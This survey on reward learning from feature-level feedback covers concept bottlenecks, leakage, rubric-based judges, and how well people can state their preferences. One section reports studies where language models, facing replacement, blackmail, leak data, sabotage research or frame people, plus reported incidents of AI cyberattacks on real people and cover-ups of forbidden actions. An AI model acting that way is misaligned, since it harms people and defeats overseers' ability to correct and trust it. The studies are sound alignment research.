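The problem is still easier to handle in a detector than in a complete reward. Anyone can check whether a size detector recognises a large blue box without knowing which box the annotator wants. A detector can also be trained on data from outside the preference task, and one that passes its tests can be useful in many people's rewards. There is a similar advantage in teaching a robot a feature before teaching it how much weight to give that feature.

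Language models can still score concepts such as factuality poorly. In one of Go and colleagues' examples, a reply attributed the Mona Lisa to "Gian Lorenzo da Sica" and dated it to the late 18th century. GPT-3.5 rated this reply as more factual than the average response and as detailed as a correct one. It rated the correct reply as even more factual, so the reward could rank the pair correctly. But if every candidate were wrong, such ratings could favour the most detailed false one.

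The name of an automatically found feature can also be misleading. Zhang and colleagues' feature for "ethical considerations" responded both to advice about privacy and to a stock closing line inviting further questions. A designer who increased its weight to encourage ethical answers might also reward that closing line.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse-autoencoder features under distribution shift. They trained classifiers on a language model's internal activity and evaluated them on eight datasets with altered test examples. For instance, some examples were in another language, and others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. Classifiers that used sparse-autoencoder features often generalised worse than plain logistic regression on the original activity.

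One classifier, built to detect the phrase "living room", used eight features, including one for mentions of living rooms and one for materials used in scientific experiments. The researchers had another language model rank the features by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the chance of scoring a positive example above a negative one by 2.4 percentage points on the shifted test, and by 5.2 points on a second task. The researchers concluded that a third task needed all eight features. The ranking model also had information about how the test examples would differ from the training examples, which a designer usually wouldn't have.

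These were classifiers, but a reward model built on the same features would make the same errors. Ordinary reward models can change their verdicts after harmless rewording, and *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) likewise attributes this to brittle internal features.

Wrong concept labels cause further errors. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that mislabeled concepts reduced image classification performance by 25% in some cases.

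### When a concept score carries something else

Even an accurate detector can undermine the bottleneck through concept leakage, where a concept's score carries information that isn't part of the concept. Suppose a readability detector gives a score of 0.9 to long readable answers and 0.6 to short readable ones. If every score above 0.5 counts as "readable", the detector classifies them all correctly. But if the reward gives readability a weight of 10, a long answer's reward is 3 higher than a short one's, which gives it a 95% chance of being preferred for its length, even though length isn't one of the reward's concepts.

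*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) reports an example of leakage in an image classifier that predicted whether a person was male. The 's score for "young" encoded the name of a basketball team. Leakage is hard to notice because it need not reduce accuracy, and can even increase it as long as the extra information remains predictive.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the model. An image of a lorry might have the concept labels of a frog. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image, so a classifier that relies on the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance (10% with ten classes). One established design that doesn't require human concept labels leaked strongly, because its final layer could predict the class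 from small differences in the concept scores. The paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

Laguna and colleagues warn about leakage but don't report a test of this kind for their reward. Their training weights predicting the concepts and predicting the preference equally, which directly pushes the encoder to put anything that predicts the preference into the concept scores. This could help explain why better concept accuracy didn't improve preference accuracy, though correlated concepts could explain it too. Go and colleagues avoid this pressure by leaving the language model that rates the features unchanged, and Oesterling and colleagues limit how much hidden information the concepts can carry by marking them only as present or absent.

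Zhang and colleagues freeze the part of the network that computes the features, but preference training still changes the layers that feed into it, so the features could change meaning during training. When they replaced the sparse autoencoder's encoder with a randomly initialised layer, the score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 73.6 to 68.4. Meaningful features helped, but a reward model could do fairly well without starting from them.

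An incomplete list of concepts can also cause leakage. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025), one proposed cause is a bottleneck too small for the information the task requires. If people care about humour and it isn't on the list, a strict bottleneck can't learn that preference, but a leaky one can encode humour in the readability score. The leaky model will predict preferences better on familiar pairs, but if a designer later lowers the weight on readability, the reward for humour will fall too.

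## Do written criteria and principles transfer further than labelled responses?

A concept bottleneck scores every response on the same fixed concepts, so it can't reward a property that its designer left out. Rubrics avoid this limit because their criteria are sentences, and a person or a language model can write new ones for each request. Some developers also train language models directly on general principles and explanations of why they matter.

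### From a sentence to a reward

To turn a rubric into a reward, a judge checks the response against each criterion and a program adds up the weighted results, as in Shan and Shao's formula.

Suppose a shop wants a message apologising to a customer whose parcel arrived late. The rubric scores the message on whether it apologises (weight 3), offers to refund the delivery charge (weight 2) and avoids blaming the courier (weight 1). Message A apologises and offers the refund but blames the courier, so it earns 5 of 6 points. Message B apologises and doesn't blame the courier but offers no refund, so it earns 4.

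Yes-or-no checks ignore differences of degree. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, have the judge compare two responses on each criterion instead. The verdict $v_k$ runs from −2 to 2, with positive numbers in favour of A, and the overall score is the weighted average:

$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

If B's apology is slightly warmer, the verdicts might be −1 for the apology, 2 for the refund and −2 for the blame. The score is then (−3 + 4 − 2)/6, or about −0.17, so B wins. A program separately checks requirements that need no judgement, such as a word limit.

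When a language model is learning from the reward, comparing responses takes more computation than scoring them separately. If the model writes 16 responses to a prompt, comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons. Jia and colleagues instead pick one response at random and compare the other 15 with it.

Their system uses both general principles and criteria written for each case. The general part is a "meta-rubric", a guideline that covers how to write rubrics, which criteria to put first and which failures are unacceptable. For each pair of responses, the judge lists the main differences and uses the meta-rubric to write weighted criteria for those differences. A guideline for a particular field, such as creative writing, can add to the general one.

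Experts wrote the first version of the general guideline, and a language model then improved it by adding, deleting and changing criteria. After each round of edits, a judge model used the new versions to judge about 2,000 pairs that people had already labelled, and the search kept the versions that agreed with people most often. The model proposing the edits saw only the overall accuracy, not the pairs, so it could less easily write rules that fit particular examples. People revise the field-specific guidelines themselves after reading the judge's mistakes.

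People's comparisons of instances help to select written principles, and the judge does not need retraining. People contribute most directly by wording the guideline. In many other systems, a language model writes the criteria and people provide only preference labels.

### Rubrics that mislead the judge

Jia and colleagues report that their system beats ordinary reward models and trained judges on four benchmarks. But the system also uses a general-purpose language model as the judge, and the one that scored the guidelines during the search had 235 billion parameters. The better scores could come from the principles or from a judge that would have done well without them.

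In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) compared the same judges with and without rubrics. They trained two eight-billion-parameter language models, Tulu 3 and Qwen3, on 5,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback to write out their reasoning before choosing between two responses. They then tested the models on the hard part of RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more attractive style.

The untrained version of each model wrote five rubrics for every pair, and GPT-5 rated them from 1 to 5. The table covers the 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (rated 4 or 5) and one bad one (rated 1 or 2).

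| Rubric given to the judge | Accuracy, Tulu 3 | Accuracy, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Bad | 39.6% | 49.3% |

A random rubric made almost no difference, but a bad one lowered each judge's accuracy by more than ten percentage points. Tulu 3 did worse than guessing when given bad rubrics. Bad criteria can therefore make a judge answer wrongly when it would have been right without them.

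The gain from good rubrics probably overestimates what a designer could achieve. GPT-5 rated rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred response from the rejected one. Choosing rubrics that way uses information about the right answer, which a judge doesn't have for a new pair.

### Learning which criteria to trust

C2 tries to learn the difference between good and bad rubrics from preference labels alone. It measures how strongly a judge favours the response that people preferred:

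$$m = \log \frac{p(\text{preferred response})}{p(\text{rejected response})}$$

Suppose the judge gives the preferred response a 60% chance without a rubric, so $m$ is 0.41. A rubric that raises the chance to 80% brings $m$ to 1.39 and counts as helpful. One that lowers it to 30% brings $m$ to −0.85 and counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 55% counts as neither, because the judge still favours the preferred response.

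For each training pair, the method generates 16 rubrics and keeps the most helpful and the most misleading. One model learns to write rubrics like the helpful ones. The judge learns to classify a rubric as helpful or misleading before it decides. If it rejects the rubric, it judges the pair again without one.

The next table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks, including RM-Bench, and then accuracy on all of RM-Bench. None of the benchmarks comes from the training data.

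| Judge | Average, Tulu 3 | Average, Qwen3 | RM-Bench, Tulu 3 | RM-Bench, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.3% | 75.0% | 56.1% | 80.1% |
| Trained to reason, no rubric | 55.0% | 74.7% | 64.9% | 81.3% |
| Trained to reason, own rubrics | 52.8% | 75.6% | 64.2% | 81.3% |
| Trained to reason, rubrics from a 32-billion-parameter model | 70.4% | 78.4% | 77.7% | 84.6% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% | 65.6% | 87.8% |

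The judge in the second row is the right baseline for C2, because it also reasons and learned from the same preference labels. C2's average is 3.3 points higher than this baseline's with Tulu 3 and 3.8 points higher with Qwen3. This is decent evidence that criteria can add something to reasoning. However, C2's judge also practised telling helpful rubrics from misleading ones, which may have improved its judgement generally and produced some of the gain.

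The choice of language model mattered far more. With no rubrics or preference training, the original Qwen3 scored about 30 points higher than the original Tulu 3. Researchers who compare a strong judge using rubrics with a weaker reward model without them could easily attribute a gap like this to the rubrics.

Rubrics from the larger model also raised Tulu 3's average by 15.4 points but Qwen3's by only 3.7. In this system, the model that writes a rubric is given both responses, so its questions can reflect its own judgement of them. Tulu 3 may have gained more because the rubrics passed on a stronger model's judgement, which was less useful to Qwen3.

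Kawabata and Sugawara also used the reward models to train language models, a harder test than classifying pairs. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a model's answers beat a reference model's, Tulu 3's win rate was 25.0% when trained with C2 and 19.0% when trained with the reasoning judge. For Qwen3, the rates were 40.9% and 38.2%. These win rates are corrected for length, so longer answers don't explain the gains.

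However, C2 has no protection against a shortcut that works on all its training data. If the preferred box were red in every training pair, the criterion "Is the box red?" would always push the judge towards the right choice, so C2 would count it as helpful. A search that scored general principles on the same pairs would also keep "prefer red boxes". But a person can read a written criterion and remove it, whereas a colour weight in a neural network is much harder to find.

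### Criteria based on the differences that matter

In *RIGHTDIFF*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) try to keep shortcuts out of the rubric from the start. Their judge lists the differences between two responses and marks each as material or immaterial. It then writes criteria based on the material differences, checks both responses against those criteria and gives a verdict.

The researchers decided in advance that factual accuracy, sound reasoning and following explicit instructions count as material, and that length, decorative formatting and filler don't unless the prompt asks for them. This feature-level judgement applies to all prompts and covers the shortcuts that ordinary reward models most often learn.

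A language model with 397 billion parameters created the training examples by going through the same steps on about 109,000 preference pairs. It wrote the criteria from the list of differences without seeing the responses, which made it harder to invent criteria to justify a response it already favoured. Chen, Huang and colleagues discarded examples in which the model's verdict disagreed with the original label.

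A smaller judge was trained on 50,000 of these examples, then by reinforcement learning on 5,000 further pairs. Its reward was the score for its verdict multiplied by the score for its reasons, as in Wang and colleagues' training on experts' explanations. If the reference list had three reasons, only the judge's first three claims counted, and each could match only one reason. Listing dozens of differences, or making one vague claim that fitted everything, therefore earned no extra reward.

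| Reward model | RewardBench | RewardBench, ordinary chat | RewardBench, difficult chat | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward (outputs only a score) | 87.6% | 99.2% | 69.5% | 67.1% |
| JudgeLRM, built on Qwen3-8B (reasons before its verdict) | 82.2% | 96.6% | 60.5% | 74.4% |
| RubricRM, built on Qwen3-8B (uses rubrics) | 82.7% | 92.2% | 76.2% | 70.0% |
| RIGHTDIFF, built on Qwen3-8B | 86.1% | 89.4% | 82.6% | 76.1% |

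RIGHTDIFF was the worst of the four on ordinary chat but the best on difficult chat and on RM-Bench, where an attractive style can mislead a judge. This would be expected if naming the material differences improves robustness more than it improves accuracy on easy cases.

The comparison is much less controlled than the one in *C2*. InternLM2-7B-Reward has a different base model, and the training data differ across the models. RIGHTDIFF also learned from a model about fifty times its size, so some of its advantage may come from that model's knowledge, as with Crome's use of Gemini. JudgeLRM beat RubricRM on RM-Bench although it wasn't designed around rubrics, which suggests that writing criteria doesn't necessarily keep a model from being swayed by style.

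### One set of examples, two principles

A rubric guides a judge during evaluation, but principles can also shape a language model's own behaviour during training. Researchers have tested this directly by keeping the examples the same and changing the stated reason.

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a language model on identical conversations about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could come from liking affordable things or from liking things associated with America, just as choosing a large red box could come from a preference for size or for colour.

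Before training on the cheese conversations, each copy was trained on synthetic documents about a "model spec", a written description of how the model should behave. One spec explained the cheese preferences by affordability and the other by pro-American values. After the cheese training, the copy with the affordability spec preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, and the other copy took more pro-American positions on political and cultural questions. Copies trained only on the documents showed these values less strongly.

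This is unusually clear evidence that a stated principle can determine how a model generalises from ambiguous examples. It also shows that the model would have applied a mistaken principle to new subjects just as readily as a correct one.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on agentic misalignment, in which a model working as an agent does something harmful to protect itself or its goals. In the test, a model handles a company's email and discovers that the company may replace it. It could try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The training examples were much simpler, each a single question and answer with no task to carry out.

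The documents and examples together reduced harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Examples with written reasoning but no documents reduced it to 48% and 14%. When Li and colleagues increased the number of examples to 80,000, however, those with reasoning brought harmful behaviour close to zero with or without the documents, at least in the second model.

The documents therefore cut the number of examples the model needed by a factor of ten to sixty, depending on the model and the type of example. That count excludes the documents themselves, which totalled 41 million tokens (pieces of words). It is less certain whether the documents also let a model generalise to situations that no number of examples would cover, because a test on which everything scores near zero can't show this.

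The researchers also compared three specs built on the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another explained the reasons behind them, and a third broke them into many detailed sub-rules. Explanations and sub-rules both reduced harmful behaviour, but explanations did more to stop models from twisting a rule to justify harm. In one model, the rate of this behaviour fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with sub-rules. In the other, it fell from 6% to zero with explanations and to 2% with sub-rules.

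### Refusals, advice and stories

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic compared several kinds of training on a similar problem (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The company wanted to reduce how often its language model Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas, where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an assistant resisted the temptation. They then had the assistant also discuss its ethics and values in these dilemmas. Finally, they tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant only gives advice.

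| Training data | Size | Misbehaviour in the three dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, correct behaviour with ethical reasoning | 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| Similar dilemmas with ethical reasoning, larger set | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

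The second and third rows come closest to isolating the effect of reasons. Both sets of examples show the assistant acting correctly in the same kind of dilemma, but the model misbehaved a fifth as often after training on the examples with ethical reasoning. That reasoning appeared in the assistant's visible answer, so the model was learning to imitate answers that contained explanations.

The advice data did as well as the larger set of dilemmas with about 1/28 of the tokens. It also did better on a separate automated audit for many kinds of misaligned behaviour, which matters more for distribution shift. Training on cases like the test improved the test score but not the audit results. The larger set contained ethical reasoning, so explaining the right answer was apparently not enough when all the cases were alike.

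The same contrast appeared in models that Anthropic released. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on the artificial dilemmas and hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. These models differ in many other ways, so the contrast supports the experiment's result but is not a second controlled test.

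Conversations about ethics reduced misbehaviour substantially only when the advice in them applied the principles well. In the last step of writing this advice, Claude revised each answer while looking at the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

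When the researchers instead used Anthropic's existing preference model to select the training responses to the dilemmas, the result was even worse than the 15% in the table. They think this model, like Claude at the time, was poor at judging how an agent should behave in such situations. Nearly all of Claude's safety training up to then had consisted of chat, and it had not carried over well to tasks that involve using tools.

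Other experiments used no demonstrations of the desired behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems behaving well, then on a small set of general conversations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Adding about 12,000 stories to the documents reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

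A model can learn what the constitution says without fully adopting it. After this training, models gave different answers to questions about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, and the gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5. But models that recalled the document better also blackmailed less often, so they had not simply memorised it.

More varied training data helped even without any new principles. The researchers took training conversations about harmful requests, varied the instructions to the assistant and added descriptions of tools it never needed. This made misbehaviour in the dilemmas fall noticeably faster, although the users' requests did not change. Some of the apparent benefit of principles could therefore come from training on a wider range of situations.

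### How far does this apply to human feedback?

These experiments are relevant because they vary whether a learner receives only the right behaviour or also the reason for it. But hardly any of the material was human feedback, because language models wrote the dilemmas, advice, documents and stories. People mainly contributed the constitution or the spec, which states what a developer wants rather than what a sample of users prefers.

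The models were also trained on the principles through a huge number of examples, totalling three million tokens, or roughly two million words. An annotator's remark that size matters and colour doesn't is about six words long. No experiment of this kind shows that a model would apply such a remark correctly to new cases after being given it once.

Principles and examples are less distinct than they sound. Each piece of advice is a response to a specific dilemma, and the model learned by imitating it. Kutasov and colleagues mostly compared examples that include explanations with examples that don't, and they found that teaching principles and demonstrating behaviour together worked best. The cheese experiment separates principles from examples more cleanly, but it still taught the principle through a large collection of documents.

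The researchers in these experiments also did not learn a reward from people's choices. They trained a language model's behaviour directly and measured misconduct, not agreement with human preferences. A method that makes a model less likely to blackmail someone might not stop a reward model from overrating long answers.

Later experience has also been less encouraging than the best figures in these studies. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Anthropic had been applying the methods of Kutasov and colleagues to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, so Lindsey's assessment comes after more than a year of progress on this problem. Lindsey also mentions incidents in which Claude and other systems aimed cyberattacks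 at real people or tried to cover up forbidden actions.

Lindsey's remark is compatible with the experiments. Kutasov and colleagues also found that much alignment training generalises only narrowly, and they say their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations. A reduction from 22% to 1% on three dilemmas is weak evidence of how a deployed model will behave across the enormous range of tasks people give it.

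However, training aimed at a benchmark sometimes generalises beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents searched for training methods that improved several public benchmarks for safety at once. For ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery, the best methods also worked on a benchmark outside the search and in multi-turn audits. Using several benchmarks for each failure may have helped, since a method that suited only one of them would have scored poorly on the rest.

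### Can a description predict what will transfer?

If written principles determined how training generalises, training on two principles with similar meanings should have similar effects. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, using 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained language models on one value at a time and measured how the models' support for the other values changed.

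Four base models were trained in two ways. One used 4,000 preference pairs in which the chosen response supported a given value more than the rejected one did, and the other used responses that a language model had written to express that value. The models were tested on dilemmas in which two values supported different actions.

Let $a$ be the share of dilemmas in which a model supports some value before training and $a'$ the share afterwards. The measure of transfer is

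$$G = \begin{cases} (a'-a)/(1-a) & \text{if support rises} \\ (a'-a)/a & \text{if support falls} \end{cases}$$

For example, suppose a model sides with honesty in 60% of dilemmas. If training on patience raises this to 80%, that closes half of the gap to 100%, and $G$ is 0.5. If training instead lowers it to 30%, $G$ is −0.5.

The researchers then tried to predict these effects from how similar the values were. Similarity between the values' written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.05 with actual transfer. Similarity between the text of responses that supported or opposed each value predicted transfer much better, even when measured with the same software. Similarity in the model's internal activity while it processed such responses predicted it best, with a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation for this type of measure was about 0.89.

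A developer who adds "be considerate" to a list of principles therefore can't tell from the wording which other values the training will strengthen or weaken. Examples of considerate behaviour are a better guide, and the particular model's representation of those examples is better still. This limits what people can expect from feature-level feedback, because a feature's name may affect the model in ways quite different from what the person using it meant.

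Every model in this experiment learned its value from examples, so the result doesn't show that principles generalise worse than examples. It does show that transfer can go in unwanted directions. Liu and colleagues point to earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. That training would have looked successful to someone who measured only how far the empathy spread.

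Similarity between values also helped predict whether a model would return to following them after a violation. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a reply that violated those values into a conversation, as if the model had written it, and checked whether the model's next reply followed the values again. This was more likely when the six values corresponded to similar internal activity (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' written descriptions was not significantly related to this recovery.

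## How well can people state what they value in general terms?

Developers can draft a principle, test it and revise it, but an annotator or a robot's owner usually has to come up with a general statement on the spot. The statement helps only if the learner can represent the features it mentions and the speaker is right about them.

### Instructions and descriptions

In their foraging study, Sumers and colleagues compared instructions, such as "take the spotted red mushroom", with descriptions, such as "spotted is worth +1". Each of the nine kinds of mushroom has a colour and a texture, and its reward is the sum of the two values. Green is worth +2, red 0 and blue −2, while spotted is worth +1, solid 0 and striped −1.

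A guide who knows these values sends one message to a tourist, who picks one mushroom from a patch containing three kinds. Given an instruction, the tourist takes the named mushroom if it is there and otherwise picks at random. Given a description, the tourist believes it and knows nothing about the other features. The chance of picking mushroom $a$ is then

$$P(a) = \frac{e^{3\hat{R}(a)}}{\sum_b e^{3\hat{R}(b)}}$$

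where $\hat{R}$ is the reward the tourist expects, with unmentioned features counting as zero.

The tourist may go on to other patches, which the guide can't see in advance. If the tourist visits $H$ patches in total, the value of a message is

$$U = \frac{1}{H}\,U_{\text{now}} + \left(1-\frac{1}{H}\right)U_{\text{later}}$$

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom (worth 1), a striped red one (−1) and a solid blue one (−2). The model gives these rewards for three possible messages:

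| Message | This patch | Average later patch | Average over two patches | Average over four patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | 0.31 | 0.79 |

The instruction is perfect for the first patch, but only a third of later patches contain a spotted red mushroom. The description of green is useless in the first patch, where nothing is green, but the most useful later. The best message therefore changes from the instruction to the description of spots, and then to the description of green, as the number of patches grows.

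Sumers and colleagues found the same shift from instructions to descriptions when they averaged over all 84 possible first patches. Instructions became more useful when each patch had five mushrooms, because a single feature is then less likely to identify the best mushroom.

People made roughly the same choices as the model. The researchers analysed 2,772 messages from 99 people, who each advised 28 tourists. Participants mostly gave instructions to tourists visiting one patch and descriptions to tourists visiting two or four. But they preferred true descriptions to exaggerated ones, although the model predicted that they would exaggerate to make tourists choose more firmly.

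An instruction can still generalise if the tourist infers why the guide gave it. A tourist that took every message literally earned an average of 0.79 in later patches. One that inferred both the guide's values and how far ahead the guide was thinking earned 0.94, mostly by learning more from instructions. Some of the advantage the table shows for descriptions therefore comes from assuming that the tourist takes messages literally.

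The researchers told participants what every feature was worth, as in the mushroom study by Peng and colleagues. The results therefore show that people know when a general statement is useful, but they don't show that people can work out a true one about their own tastes.

### Showing and telling

General statements have a particular advantage when the preference is complicated. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) paired teachers with learners, who had eight seconds to collect coloured shapes in a game. Only the teacher knew which shapes were worth +1 and which −1. Between rounds, some teachers sent written messages and others played the level themselves while the learner watched.

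After ten rounds, learners reported the value of each of the eight kinds of object. Learners who received messages gave more correct answers, and their advantage grew as the rule became more complex. A teacher could write "filled pink shapes and hollow blue shapes", but a learner who watched someone collect mostly triangles might conclude that all triangles were good. *Characterizing tradeoffs between teaching via language and demonstrations in multi-agent systems* (2023) reports a similar pattern among artificial agents, which taught easy tasks better by demonstration and hard ones better by language.

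The advantage of messages disappeared when teacher and learner perceived different features. In an earlier version of the game, described in *Show or Tell?*, Sumers, Ho and Griffiths (2020) hid the shapes and colours from some of the teachers, who could see only where each object was and how many points it was worth. The table shows the learners' average scores:

| How the teacher taught | Teacher sees shapes and colours | Teacher sees only values |
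|---|---|---|
| Written messages | 100 | 59 |
| Demonstrations | 98 | 105 |

People who played without a teacher also averaged 59, so messages from teachers who couldn't see the features did not help. These teachers wrote things like "top left corner is the best", which is useless in the next round. Demonstrations worked equally well in both conditions because the teacher only had to collect valuable objects, and the learner could look for what those objects had in common.

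Similarly, an annotator may praise an answer's tone when the reward model has no measure of tone. Annotators can also use the same word for different features. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each can use the word consistently, so asking the same person twice would not reveal the difference. Instance-level feedback avoids some of these problems, but the demonstrations in the game gave much more information than comparisons do, since each showed a whole series of good choices.

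### Do people know why they chose?

In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described small experiments in which people misreported what had influenced them. In one, they asked 52 shoppers which of four pairs of stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but shoppers preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and when asked, virtually all denied that it had influenced them.

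People also named influences that had no detectable effect. Some students watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall, and 55% of them said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings. In fact, their ratings were no lower than those of students who watched in quiet. For a reward model, the shoppers' mistake would be like leaving out a feature with a large weight, and the students' mistake would be like naming a feature with zero weight.

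Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and that others may have been right that something else mattered more.

Choice-blindness experiments test the reasons people give for a choice by secretly swapping what they chose. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed people pairs of faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, they then handed over the rejected face as if the person had chosen it. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they had preferred a face they had rejected.

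*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) adapted the method to the annotation of chatbot answers. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and justified each choice on the next page. In four trials per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants missed 91% of these swaps. One participant had chosen an answer that explained why Lucifer is associated with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer for its "specific and accurate information", although it described Lucifer as a planet.

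This doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, since real annotation systems don't swap answers. Participants also couldn't see the two answers side by side when they gave their reasons, so some may have forgotten which text was which. Methods that train on reasons are at risk, because even a fluent, specific reason may have been made up after the choice. Wu found that justifications for swapped answers didn't differ in length or timing from genuine ones.

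### Evidence that people know their own weights

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have misread the stocking experiment. On this view, the shoppers were unaware of what had caused their decision, which is different from being unaware of the decision process.

The strongest evidence that people can introspect comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights for each person. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Decision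 scientists had predicted 0.44 for homes.

People might have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To test this, the researchers showed each person's choices to someone else and paid that observer for accurate guesses of the weights. The observers' correlations were lower by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, so the people making the choices seem to have known something the observers didn't. Individuals' accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured reliably predicted who would be accurate.

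These results are compatible with the stocking experiment. Morris and colleagues listed the relevant attributes on the screen and told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, whereas no one in the stocking experiment considered position a reason for buying stockings. People may therefore be quite good at reporting the weights of features they deliberately consider, and still miss influences they would never think of as reasons.

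The way someone asks also matters. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* repeated the face-swapping experiment but had an expert guide people through describing some of their choices. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps.

People can be wrong about why they made a choice and still correctly state what they value. A shopper who picks the items on the right because of their position might say "I chose these because they're softer". The shopper is wrong about the cause, but may be right to care about softness and not position. A reward model that learned to prefer whatever is on the right would predict this shopper's choices better than one that learned to prefer softness, but it would serve the shopper less well. Errors of introspection therefore do the most damage when the aim is to predict choices, and less when the aim is to learn what people would endorse.

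### One wrong statement and one wrong comparison

A false general statement can do much more damage than a single mistaken choice. Suppose an annotator compares boxes that differ by one unit of size and picks the larger one 88 times out of 100. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the weight on size is $\ln(88/12)$, or 1.99. If the annotator had mistakenly picked the smaller box one more time, the weight would be $\ln(87/13)$, or 1.90. The predicted probability of picking the larger box would fall from 88% to 87%, and the model would still rank every pair the same way.

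If the annotator instead mistakenly says that size makes no difference, and the learner drops the feature, its prediction for every such pair falls to 50%. If the annotator says that smaller is better, and the learner reverses the weight, it ranks every such pair wrongly.

When a person names the wrong feature as their reason, methods that generate data from that answer repeat the error across many examples. With six features, the swapping method of Peng and colleagues can turn one named feature into 31 extra pairs. If the person's only real reason was one of the five features they left out, 16 of those pairs get the wrong label.

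A learner can reduce the harm from a mistaken statement by treating statements as evidence that may be wrong. Suppose the weight on size is either +1 or −1, and the learner assigns a 90% chance that a statement about its direction is correct. After the annotator says that smaller is better, the odds are nine to one in favour of −1. Each time the annotator then picks a box that is one unit larger, the learner multiplies those odds by 0.37. After three such choices the odds are 0.45 to one, so by the learner's estimate the statement is more likely false than true.

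This safeguard works only if the choices could contradict the statement. If every pair shows a large red box and a small blue one, no choice can reveal that an annotator named colour by mistake. False statements are therefore hardest to detect when comparisons are ambiguous, which is also when feature-level feedback is most valuable.

### Features that count both ways

Even a sincere and accurate statement may hold only in some situations. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In one of his examples, my having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but if I discover that you stole it from a library, it may be no reason at all.

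Dancy uses holism to argue that good moral judgement doesn't depend on general principles. General statements of preference about text face the same difficulty. A joke improves a birthday message but spoils a letter of condolence, so "I like jokes" is false as a statement about all messages.

One reply is that a more careful rule can include the exception. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge argue that holism is compatible with principles, because a principle can state the conditions under which a feature counts. In a weighted sum, this takes one more term:

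$$R = \text{joke} - 3\,(\text{joke} \times \text{condolence})$$

If each word equals 1 when it applies and 0 when it doesn't, a joke adds 1 to the score of a birthday message and subtracts 2 from the score of a letter of condolence. Weights that depend on the prompt, like those in concept bottleneck models, can also express this.

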